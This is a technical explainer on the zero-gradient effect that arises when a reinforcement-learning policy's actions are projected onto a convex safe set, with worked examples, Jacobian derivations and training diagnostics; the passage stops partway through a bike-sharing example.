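# Vanishing gradients when a policy's actions are projected onto a safety boundary

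## How projection enters policy training and where the signal goes missing

Reinforcement learning methods train a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to increase later rewards. On a physical system, some of these trials can do damage. A robot arm can hit an obstacle, and a cooling plant can let a data centre overheat. A common protection is to place a safety filter between the controller and the system, which replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one. In some designs, the learning signal also passes through this filter. When the replacement action is on the edge of what the filter permits, part of that signal vanishes. This loss is called the zero-gradient effect, or in some papers the "zero-gradient issue" or "zero-gradient problem".

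### States, actions and safe actions

At each time step, the controller observes the system's state s, which for a robot arm includes the angles and speeds of its joints, and outputs an action a, a list of real numbers such as motor torques. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Here it is a neural network μ_θ with adjustable parameters θ, and it is deterministic, so the same state always gives the same action. After each action, the system moves to a new state and yields a reward. The return is the sum of all rewards from then on, with later ones discounted by a factor γ below 1: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. Training adjusts θ to maximize the expected return J(θ).

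The slope of J cannot be computed directly because the system's dynamics and rewards are not known in closed form. Actor-critic algorithms instead train a second network, the critic Q(s, a), to estimate the return if the controller takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Most work on projection builds on deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a widely used actor-critic algorithm, or on its refinement TD3.

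The safe action set A(s) contains the actions permitted in state s. For a simulated arm with two joints, *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) requires the squares of the two torques to sum to at most 0.05, which makes the set a disc with a radius of about 0.22. For a running robot with six joints, it caps the total power output, so the set shrinks as the joints turn faster. In the paper's communication task, the action assigns sending rates to three data flows, each with three candidate paths through a backbone network, and no link may carry more than 50 packets per second.

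Collision avoidance takes the same form. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) limits how fast any part of an industrial arm can approach an obstacle once the gap falls below a threshold. That limit is linear in the joint movements. The arm had 20 such constraints, in addition to 36 on joint position, velocity and torque.

All of these sets are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two safe actions contains only safe actions. Real safe sets may not be convex, so designers often substitute a convex set that fits inside the true one.

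An action can satisfy every constraint now and still not belong in A(s). A car travelling at high speed one metre from a wall has not hit it yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, therefore separate the constraint that must hold now from the set of actions that keep safety achievable at all later times. Building that set is the hard part. It must be done before the steps described below, and the safety guarantee holds only if the set is correct.

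### Projection onto the safe action set

Nothing in an ordinary policy network keeps its output inside A(s). The raw output u = μ_θ(s) is therefore only a proposal. The projection P_s turns it into the executed action by solving a small optimisation problem:

P_s(u) = the action a in A(s) that minimises ½‖a − u‖²

The projection leaves a safe proposal unchanged and moves an unsafe one to the closest point on the boundary, which is unique because the safe set is convex. With linear constraints, the problem is a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) simplifies it further by assuming that at most one constraint is active at a time. A formula can then replace the solver. It subtracts the amount by which the proposal exceeds the limit, or zero if it does not, along the direction perpendicular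 to the constraint.

A simpler alternative to projection is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every collision. Pham and colleagues tried this first, on a two-joint arm that had to reach a target past an obstacle, with 15,000 training episodes for each penalty setting. With a penalty of 20 per collision, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle. With a penalty of 1,000, it stayed near its starting pose and ignored the more distant targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 gave similar rewards, but the arm collided half as often with a penalty of 200. Further tuning could presumably help, but the more serious problem is that a controller that learns from penalties has to collide in order to learn that collisions are bad, which is often unacceptable on real hardware.

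With projection, every executed action is safe from the first episode, however poor the policy, and the filter stays in place after training. In Pham and colleagues' tests on a simulated six-joint arm, the unconstrained policy learned to reach its targets but not to avoid collisions effectively, while the versions with projection had no collisions in 7,000 episodes. Projection added about 4 milliseconds of computation per step. Dalal and colleagues also reported no violations during training, but their result is empirical rather than proven, because they fitted the constraints to data from random actions using an approximate model.

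For the simplest sets, where each coordinate of the action has its own fixed range, the usual implementations use a method that takes less computation than projection. They pass the network's output through a hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the interval from −1 to 1, and rescale the result. Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) point out in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* that this method cannot enforce a limit on a weighted sum of coordinates. The link capacities above and the cap on power are both limits of this kind, and projection can enforce them.

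### The gradient as a product of three factors

Without a filter, DDPG improves the policy with the deterministic policy gradient, which is the chain rule applied to "parameters change the action, the action changes the return":

∇_θ J = E[ ∇_a Q(s, a) · ∇_θ μ_θ(s) ], with a = μ_θ(s)

The average E runs over the states that the policy visits. Once a projection stands between the network and the system, the parameters change the proposal, the proposal changes the executed action, and only the executed action changes the return. The chain grows by one link. Kasaura and colleagues write the gradient for this case as follows, up to notation:

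∇_θ J = E[ ∇_a Q(s, a) · ∂P_s/∂u · ∇_θ μ_θ(s) ], with u = μ_θ(s) and a = P_s(u)

The first factor is the critic's gradient at the executed action, a row of m numbers for an action with m coordinates. It gives the direction in which the estimated return rises fastest. The last factor is the policy network's own derivative, a matrix with one column per parameter that describes how the proposed action changes with each parameter. The middle factor is the Jacobian of the projection, an m-by-m matrix that describes how the executed action changes when the proposed action changes slightly.

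Strictly inside the safe action set, the proposed and executed actions are the same, so this matrix is the identity and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. When the proposal is outside the set, moving it slightly in some directions does not change the executed action. The Jacobian multiplies the critic's gradient by zero in those directions, so those components never reach the policy's parameters, however large they are.

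The outer factors can also be small, because a critic may be flat when it has learned little and a network may saturate. These problems come and go during training, and they affect every actor-critic algorithm. The zeros in the middle factor come from the geometry of the set and the position of the proposal, so a better critic doesn't remove them.

Gros and colleagues showed that deleting the middle factor and training as if the filter were absent generally biases the gradient. Kasaura and colleagues also raise a practical objection to a common baseline that trains the critic on executed actions but updates the policy at its raw proposals. This critic is trained only on safe actions, so its slope at an unsafe proposal is extrapolated.

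All of this applies to deterministic policies trained by sending gradients through the action. Some algorithms instead sample actions at random and raise the probability of those that turned out well. For these, Gros and colleagues obtained an unbiased gradient without a Jacobian, provided that the algorithm uses the probability of the proposed action and judges the outcome by the executed action.

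### A constraint that acts as a ReLU

Lin and colleagues illustrate the loss with the smallest possible case. A policy network with one hidden layer outputs a single number, and the action must not be negative. The closest non-negative number to u is u itself if u is positive, and 0 otherwise. So the projection is

P(u) = max(0, u)

which machine learning knows as the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

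Suppose the critic is Q(a) = −(a − 2)², so the best action is 2, and the policy proposes −0.8, which is projected to 0. The critic's slope at 0 is 4, a strong signal to increase the action. But the projection's slope at −0.8 is 0, so the product of the two, which is the gradient that reaches the policy, is also 0. If the policy had proposed 0.3, which is already legal, the critic's slope would have been 3.4 and the projection's slope 1, so the policy would have received the full 3.4. The illegal proposal produces no gradient even though it is further from the optimum.

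The return also doesn't depend on how far the proposed action is outside the safety boundary. Proposals of −0.01 and −50 are both projected to 0, so they earn the same return. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

Software that differentiates through the projection correctly computes a derivative of zero, because a slightly different negative proposal would change nothing. But a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and here the proposal must cross a flat stretch before the result improves.

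Sometimes the flat stretch is harmless. If the critic above peaked at −1 instead of 2, the executed action 0 would already be the best permitted one, and the missing gradient would not reduce the return in that state. The flat stretch is harmful when better safe actions exist and the policy gets no signal to move towards them.

A zero gradient in a single state seldom stops learning either. All states share the same parameters, so updates from other states may happen to move the proposal back across the boundary. Lin and colleagues see a danger when the effect covers a large part of the state space, because most samples then contribute nothing and learning slows down. They expect this to be worst early in training, when an untrained network's proposals are likely to lie far from the permitted set. That is plausible, but it depends on where the set lies. In their communication network, the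 policy with a differentiable projection layer began with small sending rates that mostly respected the link capacities. It produced more violations later, as it raised the rates to increase its return.

### Where the term comes from

The first projection layers for deep reinforcement learning were promoted as differentiable. Pham and colleagues described OptLayer, released as a preprint in 2017 and published in 2018, as fully differentiable, "enabling future end-to-end learning under safety constraints". In their own experiments, however, they did not send gradients through the layer, but gave a standard policy optimiser the proposed actions, the corrected actions or both as ordinary data. In 2018, Dalal and colleagues described their safety layer as differentiable "almost everywhere, as is ReLu". The comparison also applies to vanishing gradients, since a ReLU's derivative is zero for all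 negative inputs.

In 2020, Gros and colleagues derived the projection's Jacobian for general constraints and found that it removes the gradient's components normal to the active constraints. They included the Jacobian in the formula because omitting it gives the wrong gradient, but they did not examine how removing those components affects the speed of learning.

Lin and colleagues raised that question a year later and named the problem "zero-gradient". They traced it to the tight coupling between the parameter update and the projection layer. They claimed that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had discussed the issue before in action-constrained reinforcement learning, where every action must satisfy given constraints. This seems fair as a claim about a training problem, though the 2020 paper already contained the algebra behind it.

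Designers still have to deal with this effect. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a projection as the policy's constraint layer and trains end to end through it. *SAGE* (2026), a method for robots that work next to people, avoids differentiating through the exact projection near active constraints because doing so "removes normal sensitivity", meaning sensitivity perpendicular to the boundary. The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) describes the same saturation in networks that learn from labelled examples or a task cost, and attributes it to any map that collapses the points outside a set onto its boundary, such as closest-point projection.

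### The box example

The ReLU is an extreme case because the boundary of the non-negative numbers is a single point. There is no direction along it, so the whole gradient disappears. With two or more coordinates, a boundary has directions along it, and part of the gradient can survive.

Take an action with two coordinates, a₁ and a₂, and let the safe action set be the square |a₁| ≤ 1, |a₂| ≤ 1. In the state under consideration the critic is

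Q(a) = −(a₁ − 0.5)² − a₂²

and the policy proposes (2, 0.5). The best action is (0.5, 0), comfortably inside the square, so safety and reward do not conflict. The proposal's first coordinate exceeds its limit by 1. Its second coordinate is legal but not ideal. A good sequence of updates would bring the first down by 1.5 and the second by 0.5.

An engineer with a plain box like this one would normally use the hyperbolic tangent and avoid the problem. The square is a useful example because every factor of the gradient is simple enough to work out by hand, including the one that determines how much of each correction reaches the policy.

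## Working out which part of the gradient is lost

In the box example, the projection turns the proposal (2, 0.5) into the executed action (1, 0.5). The critic's gradient at the executed action is (−2(1 − 0.5), −2 · 0.5) = (−1, −1), so the return would rise if either coordinate fell. The projection's Jacobian removes the first component of this gradient, so only the second reaches the policy. For most safe sets used in practice, an engineer can write down the Jacobian from the list of active constraints.

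### One flat constraint

Take a single limit nᵀa ≤ b, where n is a vector of length 1 that points straight out of the safe set. For a proposal u, the closed-form projection of Dalal and colleagues then reads:

P(u) = u − max(0, nᵀu − b) n

Differentiating this gives two cases:

∂P/∂u = I if nᵀu < b, and ∂P/∂u = I − nnᵀ if nᵀu > b

The matrix nnᵀ extracts the normal component of a vector, so I − nnᵀ removes that component and leaves the tangential ones unchanged. Because I − nnᵀ does not depend on the size of the violation, a small violation removes as much of the gradient as a large one.

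The missing part of the gradient is harder to see when the boundary is slanted. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024), which presents a method for building hard constraints into a network's output, gives an example in which the first output must be at least as large as the second. The raw output (3, 5) violates this constraint, and the projection moves it to (4, 4). Every entry of the projection's Jacobian at that point is ½. A gradient of (1, 0) becomes (½, ½), and a gradient of (1, 1) is unchanged, but a gradient of (1, −1), which points directly into the permitted region, becomes zero. Someone who checked (½, ½) one coordinate at a time would find a signal in both and might conclude that nothing was missing.

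### Several constraints at once

Now let k constraints be active. Stack their normals as the rows of a k-by-d matrix A, where d is the number of action coordinates, and their limits in a vector b, so that the executed action satisfies Aa = b. At the closest point, the correction must be a combination of the active normals:

u − a = Aᵀλ, with no negative entry in λ

The entries of λ are the Lagrange multipliers, which measure how hard each constraint pushes back. Multiplying both sides by A and using Aa = b gives λ = (AAᵀ)⁻¹(Au − b). Substituting this back gives the executed action and its derivative:

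a = u − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Au − b)

∂P/∂u = I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A

The derivation requires independent normals, since otherwise AAᵀ has no inverse. It also requires the same constraints to stay active when u changes slightly, which holds when every multiplier is strictly positive. Under these conditions the Jacobian has rank d − k, so each active constraint removes one direction. In the communication task with nine sending rates, three links at full capacity would leave six directions, provided their constraints are independent and no other limit is active. When k = d, the executed action is at a corner of the safe set. A is then square and invertible, so Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A equals I and the Jacobian is zero.

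If the normals of the constraints meeting at a point are linearly dependent, as with three limits through one corner in the plane, it is enough to keep an independent subset of them, because only the number of independent directions matters.

The lost part of the gradient can also be computed for a single training sample by solving the projection, keeping the constraints whose multipliers are clearly above the solver's tolerance, and stacking their normals as rows in A. The part of the critic's gradient g that doesn't reach the policy is then Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹Ag. This calculation doesn't need a differentiable solver.

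The same structure appears outside reinforcement learning. *You Shall Pass* (Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt, 2023) studies "predict and optimize", where a network predicts the unknown parameters of an optimisation problem and learns from the quality of the resulting decision. Its zero-gradient theorem covers general concave objectives over convex sets, with projection as a special case. If the true objective's gradient at the decision is a combination of the normals of the active constraints, the gradient for the network's parameters is zero, even when the decision is not optimal. The space of gradients that vanish grows with the number of active constraints, and in the worst case every gradient vanishes.

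For projection, they add that the Jacobian is diagonal in a suitable basis, with a zero for each active normal and a one for each remaining direction. They state this for convex constraints in general, but the entries of one are correct only if the active constraints are flat. A ball is a counterexample, as shown below.

### Safe sets described by generators

Many safety filters store a zonotope instead of a list of faces. A zonotope is the set of all points c + Gβ with every entry of β between −1 and 1. The vector c is the centre, and the columns of G, called generators, are the directions in which the set extends. A box is a zonotope whose generators are perpendicular to each other. Zonotopes are compact and well suited to computing which states a system can reach.

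*Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf et al., 2025) proves that in this case the Jacobian has full rank d for a safe proposal and rank below d for an unsafe one (Theorem 1). The theorem assumes that the projection is differentiable at the proposal and that every active bound has a strictly positive multiplier, a condition called strict complementary slackness.

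The proof also identifies the directions in which the gradient survives. At the executed action, some entries of β are stuck at −1 or 1 and the others are free to move either way. Differentiating the optimality conditions shows that the stuck entries do not respond to small changes in the proposal. The Jacobian is therefore the orthogonal projector onto the span of the free generators. The correction u − a is perpendicular to all of these generators, so they cannot span the whole space and the rank is at most d − 1. Walter and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse to form the projector, so the generators need not be linearly independent.

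In the box example, c is zero and the generators are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The executed action (1, 0.5) has β = (1, 0.5), so only the second generator is free. The projector onto it is the diagonal matrix with entries (0, 1), which equals I − nnᵀ for n = (1, 0).

Their setting differs from DDPG because they train through a differentiable simulator, which supplies the exact gradient of the reward instead of a critic's estimate. The same Jacobian multiplies this gradient, so it also loses its normal component.

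### Curved boundaries also weaken what survives

Suppose the safe set is a ball of radius r around the origin and the proposal is at a distance ρ > r from it. The projection rescales the proposal to length r, so P(u) = ru/‖u‖. Its derivative is

∂P/∂u = (r/ρ)(I − nnᵀ), with n = u/‖u‖

The normal part is zero, as before. The tangential part is now multiplied by r/ρ, because moving the proposal sideways by a small distance δ turns its direction by about δ/ρ radians, which moves the executed action by only about rδ/ρ.

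For the two-joint arm of Lin and colleagues, r = √0.05 ≈ 0.224. Suppose the proposal is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the critic's gradient is (0, 1). The gradient's normal component, of length 0.8, vanishes, and its tangential component shrinks from 0.6 to 0.13. This leaves 13% of the gradient's length, although only one constraint is active.

If the updates acted on the proposal alone, each step would also make the next one weaker. A step of length δ along the tangent slightly increases the proposal's distance, from ρ to √(ρ² + δ²), which makes the factor r/ρ smaller.

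Gros and colleagues cover flat and curved constraints with one formula. Write the safe set as s(a) ≤ 0, and let N be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the tangential directions at the executed action. The Jacobian is then

M = N(NᵀHN)⁻¹Nᵀ, with H = I + ∇²(μᵀs)

where μ contains the multipliers of the active constraints and ∇² takes second derivatives with respect to the action. The formula holds under two conditions. The gradients of the active constraints must be linearly independent, and the executed action must be a strict minimum of the distance to second order, which makes NᵀHN positive definite.

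For flat constraints, the second derivatives are zero, so H is the identity and M reduces to NNᵀ. This equals I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A, but is built from the directions that survive instead of those that vanish. With no active constraint, N is the identity. When the constraints block every direction, Gros and colleagues set N to zero. For the ball, the constraint s(a) = ½(‖a‖² − r²) has the multiplier μ = ρ/r − 1, so H = (ρ/r)I and the factor r/ρ reappears in M.

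The curvature of a convex constraint can only increase H, so the surviving part of the gradient never grows. It can grow if the safe set is not convex. If the forbidden region is a disc of radius r and the proposal lies inside it at distance ρ from the centre, the tangential factor is again r/ρ, which is now larger than 1. At the centre, all boundary points are equally close, so the second condition fails and the derivative does not exist.

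### Where the Jacobian jumps

All of these formulas exclude weakly active constraints, which hold with equality at the executed action but have a multiplier of zero. The simplest case is a proposal that already lies exactly on the boundary, so the projection does not move it.

The derivative of the executed action can also jump at proposals outside the safe set. In the box example, the Jacobian has the diagonal (0, 1) at the proposal (2, 0.99) and is zero at (2, 1.01). Between them, at (2, 1), the second constraint is weakly active, and the derivative depends on the direction of the change. Lowering the proposal's second coordinate lowers the executed action's second coordinate by the same amount, but raising it has no effect. The executed action varies continuously throughout.

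Gros and colleagues disregard these points because the states that produce them have zero measure, so a policy should practically never hit one. Veviurko and colleagues make nearly the same argument but qualify it with "in most cases". Walter and colleagues choose any element of the Clarke subdifferential, which contains the limits of the Jacobians at nearby points and all weighted averages of those limits. At (2, 1), they could choose any diagonal matrix with diagonal entries (0, t), where t is between 0 and 1.

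This is enough to compute a gradient, but the jump still affects training. An ordinary update can move a proposal across the boundary, and the next gradient then lacks a component that was at full strength one step earlier.

### The box example without a remedy

Suppose gradient ascent acts directly on the proposal (2, 0.5), with a step size of 0.1. The surviving gradient is (0, −1), so the first step gives (2, 0.4). Each further step multiplies the second coordinate by 0.8. After ten steps, the second coordinate is about 0.05 and the first is still exactly 2.

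The proposal settles at (2, 0), and the executed action is (1, 0). The value has risen from −0.5 to −0.25, which is half of the possible improvement, since the best safe action (0.5, 0) has value 0. The critic's gradient at (1, 0) is (−1, 0), which points from the boundary towards the optimum, but the projection's Jacobian maps it to zero.

Other starting points do better or worse:

| Proposal | Executed action | Critic's gradient | Surviving gradient | Ascent settles at | Final value |
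|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.5) | (0.8, 0.5) | (−0.6, −1) | (−0.6, −1) | (0.5, 0) | 0 |
| (2, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) | (2, 0) | −0.25 |
| (0.5, 3) | (0.5, 1) | (0, −2) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 3) | −1 |
| (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, 3) | −1.25 |

The proposal (2, 3) projects to a corner and loses the whole gradient, although its critic gradient is the largest of the four. The proposal (0.5, 3) also receives no gradient, even though only one constraint is active, because its first coordinate is already right and the tangential component was therefore already zero. The number of active constraints equals the number of directions the Jacobian removes, but how much of the gradient is lost depends on the direction of the critic's gradient.

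Projection sends more proposals to corners than the corners' size suggests. Markgraf and colleagues use the normal cone to describe which proposals share an executed action. The cone is the set of all outward directions that the active constraints block at that point. It is a single ray on a flat edge of the square but a full quadrant at the corner (1, 1), so projection sends every proposal with both coordinates above 1 to that corner.

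If proposals were spread evenly over the larger square from −2 to 2, a quarter of them would be safe, half would be projected onto an edge and a quarter onto a corner. With six coordinates instead of two, under 2% would be safe and under 2% would be projected onto a corner, where no gradient is left. The average proposal would lose the gradient in three of its six directions. Real policies do not spread their proposals evenly, but the calculation suggests that in higher dimensions most proposals lose part of the gradient and few lose all of it.

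### A plateau in the return

The vanished component looks like an error in the gradient, but it is the correct derivative. Define F(u) = Q(P(u)), the return as a function of the proposal. For any proposal with u₁ > 1 and |u₂| ≤ 1,

F(u) = −0.25 − u₂²

and u₁ does not appear. The proposals (2, 0.5), (1.9, 0.5) and (1.1, 0.5) all have the value −0.5. Only below 1 does the value change, to −0.41 at (0.9, 0.5). With an exact critic, an unbiased estimate of the slope in the first coordinate at (2, 0.5) must therefore average to zero.

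This affects which repairs can work. If the gradient were biased, a more accurate critic or a better estimator might correct it. On a plateau, these only confirm the zero with greater precision. Second derivatives do not help either, since F is constant in u₁ across the whole region and its curvature in that direction is also zero. (If the projection belongs to the environment instead, the flat stretch moves into the critic, and policies that sample their actions at random face a different problem again.)

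The projection also makes the optimisation problem harder, because it gives F a suboptimal local maximum at (2, 0). Every nearby proposal has a value of −0.25 or less, so a method that searches only nearby proposals can't find an improvement. A method that searched over safe actions directly would not get stuck this way, because the original critic has a single peak and the safe set is convex.

Leaving out M generally biases the gradient, as Gros and colleagues say. In the box example, however, the biased gradient (−1, −1) would bring the proposal inside the box and lead it to the optimum, while the unbiased gradient (0, −1) leaves it at (2, 0). An unbiased gradient gives the right slope at the current proposal, but following that slope isn't guaranteed to lead to a good action. To get a signal on the plateau, a designer has to change the objective, the derivative or the map from proposals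 to safe actions.

### Where the best safe action lies

In the box example, the best safe action is in the interior and the plateau reduces performance. If the critic's peak moves from 0.5 to 3, so that Q(a) = −(a₁ − 3)² − a₂², the best safe action becomes (1, 0), on the boundary. A proposal starting at (2, 0.5) again slides to (2, 0), but the executed action, (1, 0), is now optimal. The critic's gradient at (1, 0) is (4, 0), which points out of the safe set. The projection's Jacobian removes this gradient, but following it could not have produced a better safe action.

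The deleted part of the gradient is Aᵀw, where w = (AAᵀ)⁻¹Ag, and the signs of the entries of w distinguish the two cases. If the critic is concave in the action, no tangential part of the gradient remains, and no entry of w is negative, then the executed action is the best safe one. A negative entry means that moving the action inward from the corresponding constraint would improve the return. In the example, w is −1 at (1, 0) for the original critic and 4 for the shifted critic.

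Even when the best safe action is on the boundary, the policy may not find it. With the shifted critic and the proposal (2, 3), the executed action is the corner (1, 1), where w = (4, −2). The action should move down the edge to (1, 0), but the Jacobian is zero, so the proposal doesn't move.

Markgraf and colleagues illustrate both kinds of failure with learned critics. They fixed a single state, trained a critic for it and updated the action for 50 steps by gradient descent through the projection. In a quadrotor balancing task, the best action was safe, but the updates did not move the action in the normal direction, and it never reached the best action. In a navigation task, the best action was unsafe, and the action eventually got stuck on a vertex of the safe set. Both examples cover only a single state, so they show that the failures occur with learned critics but not how often they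 occur in training.

Even when the executed action is optimal, the proposal can stay outside the safety boundary indefinitely. This can happen even if the proposal starts inside. With the shifted critic and a step size of 0.1, a proposal at (0.9, 0) has a gradient of 4.2 in its first coordinate, so one step moves that coordinate to 1.32. The gradient vanishes there, so nothing brings the proposal back to 1. The policy achieves the best safe return only because the filter corrects its proposal at every step, and without the filter the system would execute an unsafe action.

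A policy that relies on the correction is also sensitive to the position of the limit. With the original critic and the proposal settled at (2, 0), if an engineer relaxes the limit on a₁ from 1 to 1.5, the executed action moves to (1.5, 0) and its value falls from −0.25 to −1. The larger safe set makes this policy worse because the old limit held the action closer to the optimum than the policy's own proposal. Safe sets that vary from state to state can have the same effect even if no one changes the settings.

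### How shared parameters can move a proposal inside

The calculations so far treat the proposal as a free variable. Markgraf and colleagues did the same in their illustrations, where they stored the action as a list of numbers with no network behind it. This isolates the geometry but leaves out the possibility that updates from other states may still move the action through shared network weights. Walter and colleagues write that a gradient parallel to the normal leaves the optimisation "stuck indefinitely", which is true for a single free action but too strong for a network that serves many states.

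Updates from other states can also move a blocked proposal, in either direction. Suppose the first action coordinate is u₁ = wx, where x describes the state and w is a single shared parameter, currently 2. In state A, x = 1 and the proposal is 2, as in the box example. In state B, x = 0.4 and the proposal is 0.8, which is safe. State A contributes no gradient to w, so B alone decides what happens next:

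- If the best action in B is 0.2, B pulls w down towards 0.5. Once w falls below 1, the proposal in A is inside the box and has its own gradient again. Both states reach their optimum at w = 0.5.
- If the best action in B is 0.6, w stops at 1.5 and the proposal in A stays outside.
- If the best action in B is 0.9, w rises to 2.25 and the proposal in A moves further away.

Even in the first case, the update uses no information about the constraint that blocks part of state A's gradient. Updates from nearby states are more likely to move state A's proposal back inside the boundary when those states have similar best actions and many of their proposals are already safe. If most proposals in a region are outside the same boundary, the states whose updates would have to correct them have lost the same gradient component.

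## Detecting and measuring the effect in a training run

How much gradient a policy loses depends on where its proposed actions fall, which changes during training. A flat learning curve isn't enough to diagnose the problem, because many other faults also cause one. An engineer can measure the lost gradient directly at each policy update, mostly from values already computed during the projection.

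### What to log, in order

The measurements should use the states in the current training batch and the current policy's proposals for them, without exploration noise. DDPG and similar algorithms add random noise to their actions while collecting data, which can push safe proposals over the limit. If the limit on a coordinate is 1, a proposal of 0.95 is safe, but noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 pushes the action over the limit in 31% of steps.

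The simplest measure is the share of states with at least one active constraint. If it is close to zero, the projection's Jacobian is almost always the identity, and any trouble has another cause. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes infeasible proposals as typical at the start of training, so a high share early on is no surprise. A share that stays high or rises later is more worrying.

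The next quantity to measure is k, the number of active constraints in each state. If the constraints are independent, the gradient passes through the projection in d − k directions, where d is the number of action coordinates. A histogram of k is more useful than its mean. With two coordinates, a mean of 1 can come from a policy whose proposals all project to edges (k = 1), or from one with half its proposals already safe (k = 0) and half projected to corners (k = 2). For a zonotope, the number of remaining directions is the rank of the free generators.

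The distance from proposal to executed action is 1 in the box example and 2.24 for the proposal (2, 3). With flat constraints, this distance does not affect the Jacobian, but it is how far the proposal must move before the normal part of the gradient returns. If proposals typically move by 0.01 per update, a distance of 1 requires at least 100 updates in the right direction, all driven by something other than the blocked gradient.

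The share of proposals outside the boundary and their distance from it can change by very different amounts. *SAGE* trains through a softened projection, and in its experiments the softening reduced proposal violations by 48.8% and the size of the corrections by 85.2%. If an exact projection had followed, the proposals still outside would have lost the entire normal component of their gradient, even though they were much closer to the boundary.

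The last quantity measures the loss itself. Let g be the critic's gradient at the executed action and J the Jacobian of the projection. The ratio of gradient norms before and after the projection layer is

R = ‖Jᵀg‖ / ‖g‖

R is the size of the gradient with respect to the proposal divided by the size of g, the gradient with respect to the executed action. For a safe proposal, R is 1. In the box example, g = (−1, −1) and the gradient with respect to the proposal is (0, −1), so R = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. At the corner, R is 0. Automatic differentiation software can keep both gradients during the ordinary backward pass, so measuring R adds almost no computation. The loss must contain only the critic's term when R is measured, because a penalty on the distance between the proposal and the executed action would add its own gradient to the numerator. The engineer should also leave out states where g is close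 to zero, because dividing by so small a number makes R meaningless.

### Reading the ratio

Averaging R over a batch can mislead because it weights every proposal equally, regardless of the size of its critic gradient. The four proposals in the table for the box example have ratios of 1, 0.71, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.43, but the two with a ratio of 0 have the largest critic gradients. Dividing the sum of the gradient norms after backpropagation through the projection by the sum before it gives 0.32, which better describes how much of the critic's gradient reaches the policy.

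The ratio R can fall even when no more constraints have become active. As the proposal in the box example moves from (2, 0.5) to (2, 0.05), R falls from 0.71 to 0.10 while k stays at 1, because the tangential part of the gradient shrinks when the second coordinate is nearly right. For comparison, √((d − k)/d) is the root-mean-square ratio for flat constraints when the critic's gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. A measured ratio far below this value means that most of the remaining gradient points across the boundary.

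R alone doesn't show whether that is harmful, since R can also be 0 when the executed action is already the best safe one. The engineer should therefore also log the share of blocked states in which w = (AAᵀ)⁻¹Ag has a negative entry for an inequality constraint. An equivalent check is to evaluate the critic slightly inside the boundary. In the box example, where the critic peaks at 0.5, its value rises as the action moves inward. If the peak were at 3, moving from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0) would lower the value from −4 to −4.41.

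To estimate how much the lost gradient lowers the value of the policy's actions, the engineer can repeat the single-state ascent of Markgraf and colleagues on states from a real run and compare it with a second ascent from the same executed action. At each step, the second ascent moves along the critic's gradient, projects the result back into the safe set, and continues from the projected action, so it can't get stuck outside the set. In the box example, the first ascent ends at a value of −0.25 and the second at 0, so the effect lowers the value by 0.25 in that state, an estimate that is only as accurate as the critic.

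The probe also leaves out updates from other states that share the network's weights. To see whether these updates bring blocked proposals back toward the safe region, the engineer can record how far each blocked proposal moves along the outward normal in a real policy update. Consistently inward movement means that they do. Movement near zero or outward, together with many negative entries in w, is strong evidence that the effect is impeding the policy's learning.

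### The bike-sharing measurement

Lin and colleagues made this before-and-after comparison on a simulated bike-sharing system. Each action distributes 150 bikes among five stations, each with room for 35, under random demand. The reward subtracts penalties for moving bikes, for customers who find no bike, and for bikes that exceed a station's capacity. The methods they tested included DDPG with OptLayer, which trains the policy through a differentiable projection.

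In one study, the norm of the gradient with respect to the policy's proposed actions was mostly close to zero during training, while the norm with respect to the executed actions, after the projection layer, was never zero. The policy made almost no progress. The norms were published only as curves, so there is no published value of R to compare with other tasks.

The comparison is good evidence that the layer removed the gradient, because a flat critic would have produced small gradients on both sides of the layer. The network's output units can't explain the gap either, because the measurement starts after them.

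The lack of progress is weaker evidence, because some of the difference in learning probably comes from how often each policy was updated. OptLayer was slow, so Lin and colleagues updated its policy only once every 50 steps. Training ran for 100,000 steps, of which the first 10,000 only collected data, so OptLayer's policy was updated about 1,800 times. Their own algorithm, which avoids differentiating the projection, updated its policy at every step, or about 90,000 times.

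### Why this task may lose so much

The shape of the safe set probably explains the near-zero gradients, but this is an inference. In the paper's smaller version, with three stations and 90 bikes, the entries must sum to 90 and each must lie between 0 and 35. Neither the main text nor the appendix restates these constraints for five stations, so the calculation below assumes that the same rules apply with a sum of 150.

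The five stations have room for 175 bikes and share 150, so 25 spaces are always empty, and an allocation determines where those spaces are. No station can have more than 25 empty spaces, so each holds at least 10 bikes and the lower limit of 0 is never active. The safe set is a four-dimensional simplex, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a triangle. At each of its five corners, one station holds 10 bikes and the other four are full. The four capacity limits and the fixed total then give five independent active constraints on five coordinates, so the projection's Jacobian is zero.

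The projection onto this set has a simple form:

aᵢ = min(35, uᵢ + t), with t chosen so that the entries sum to 150

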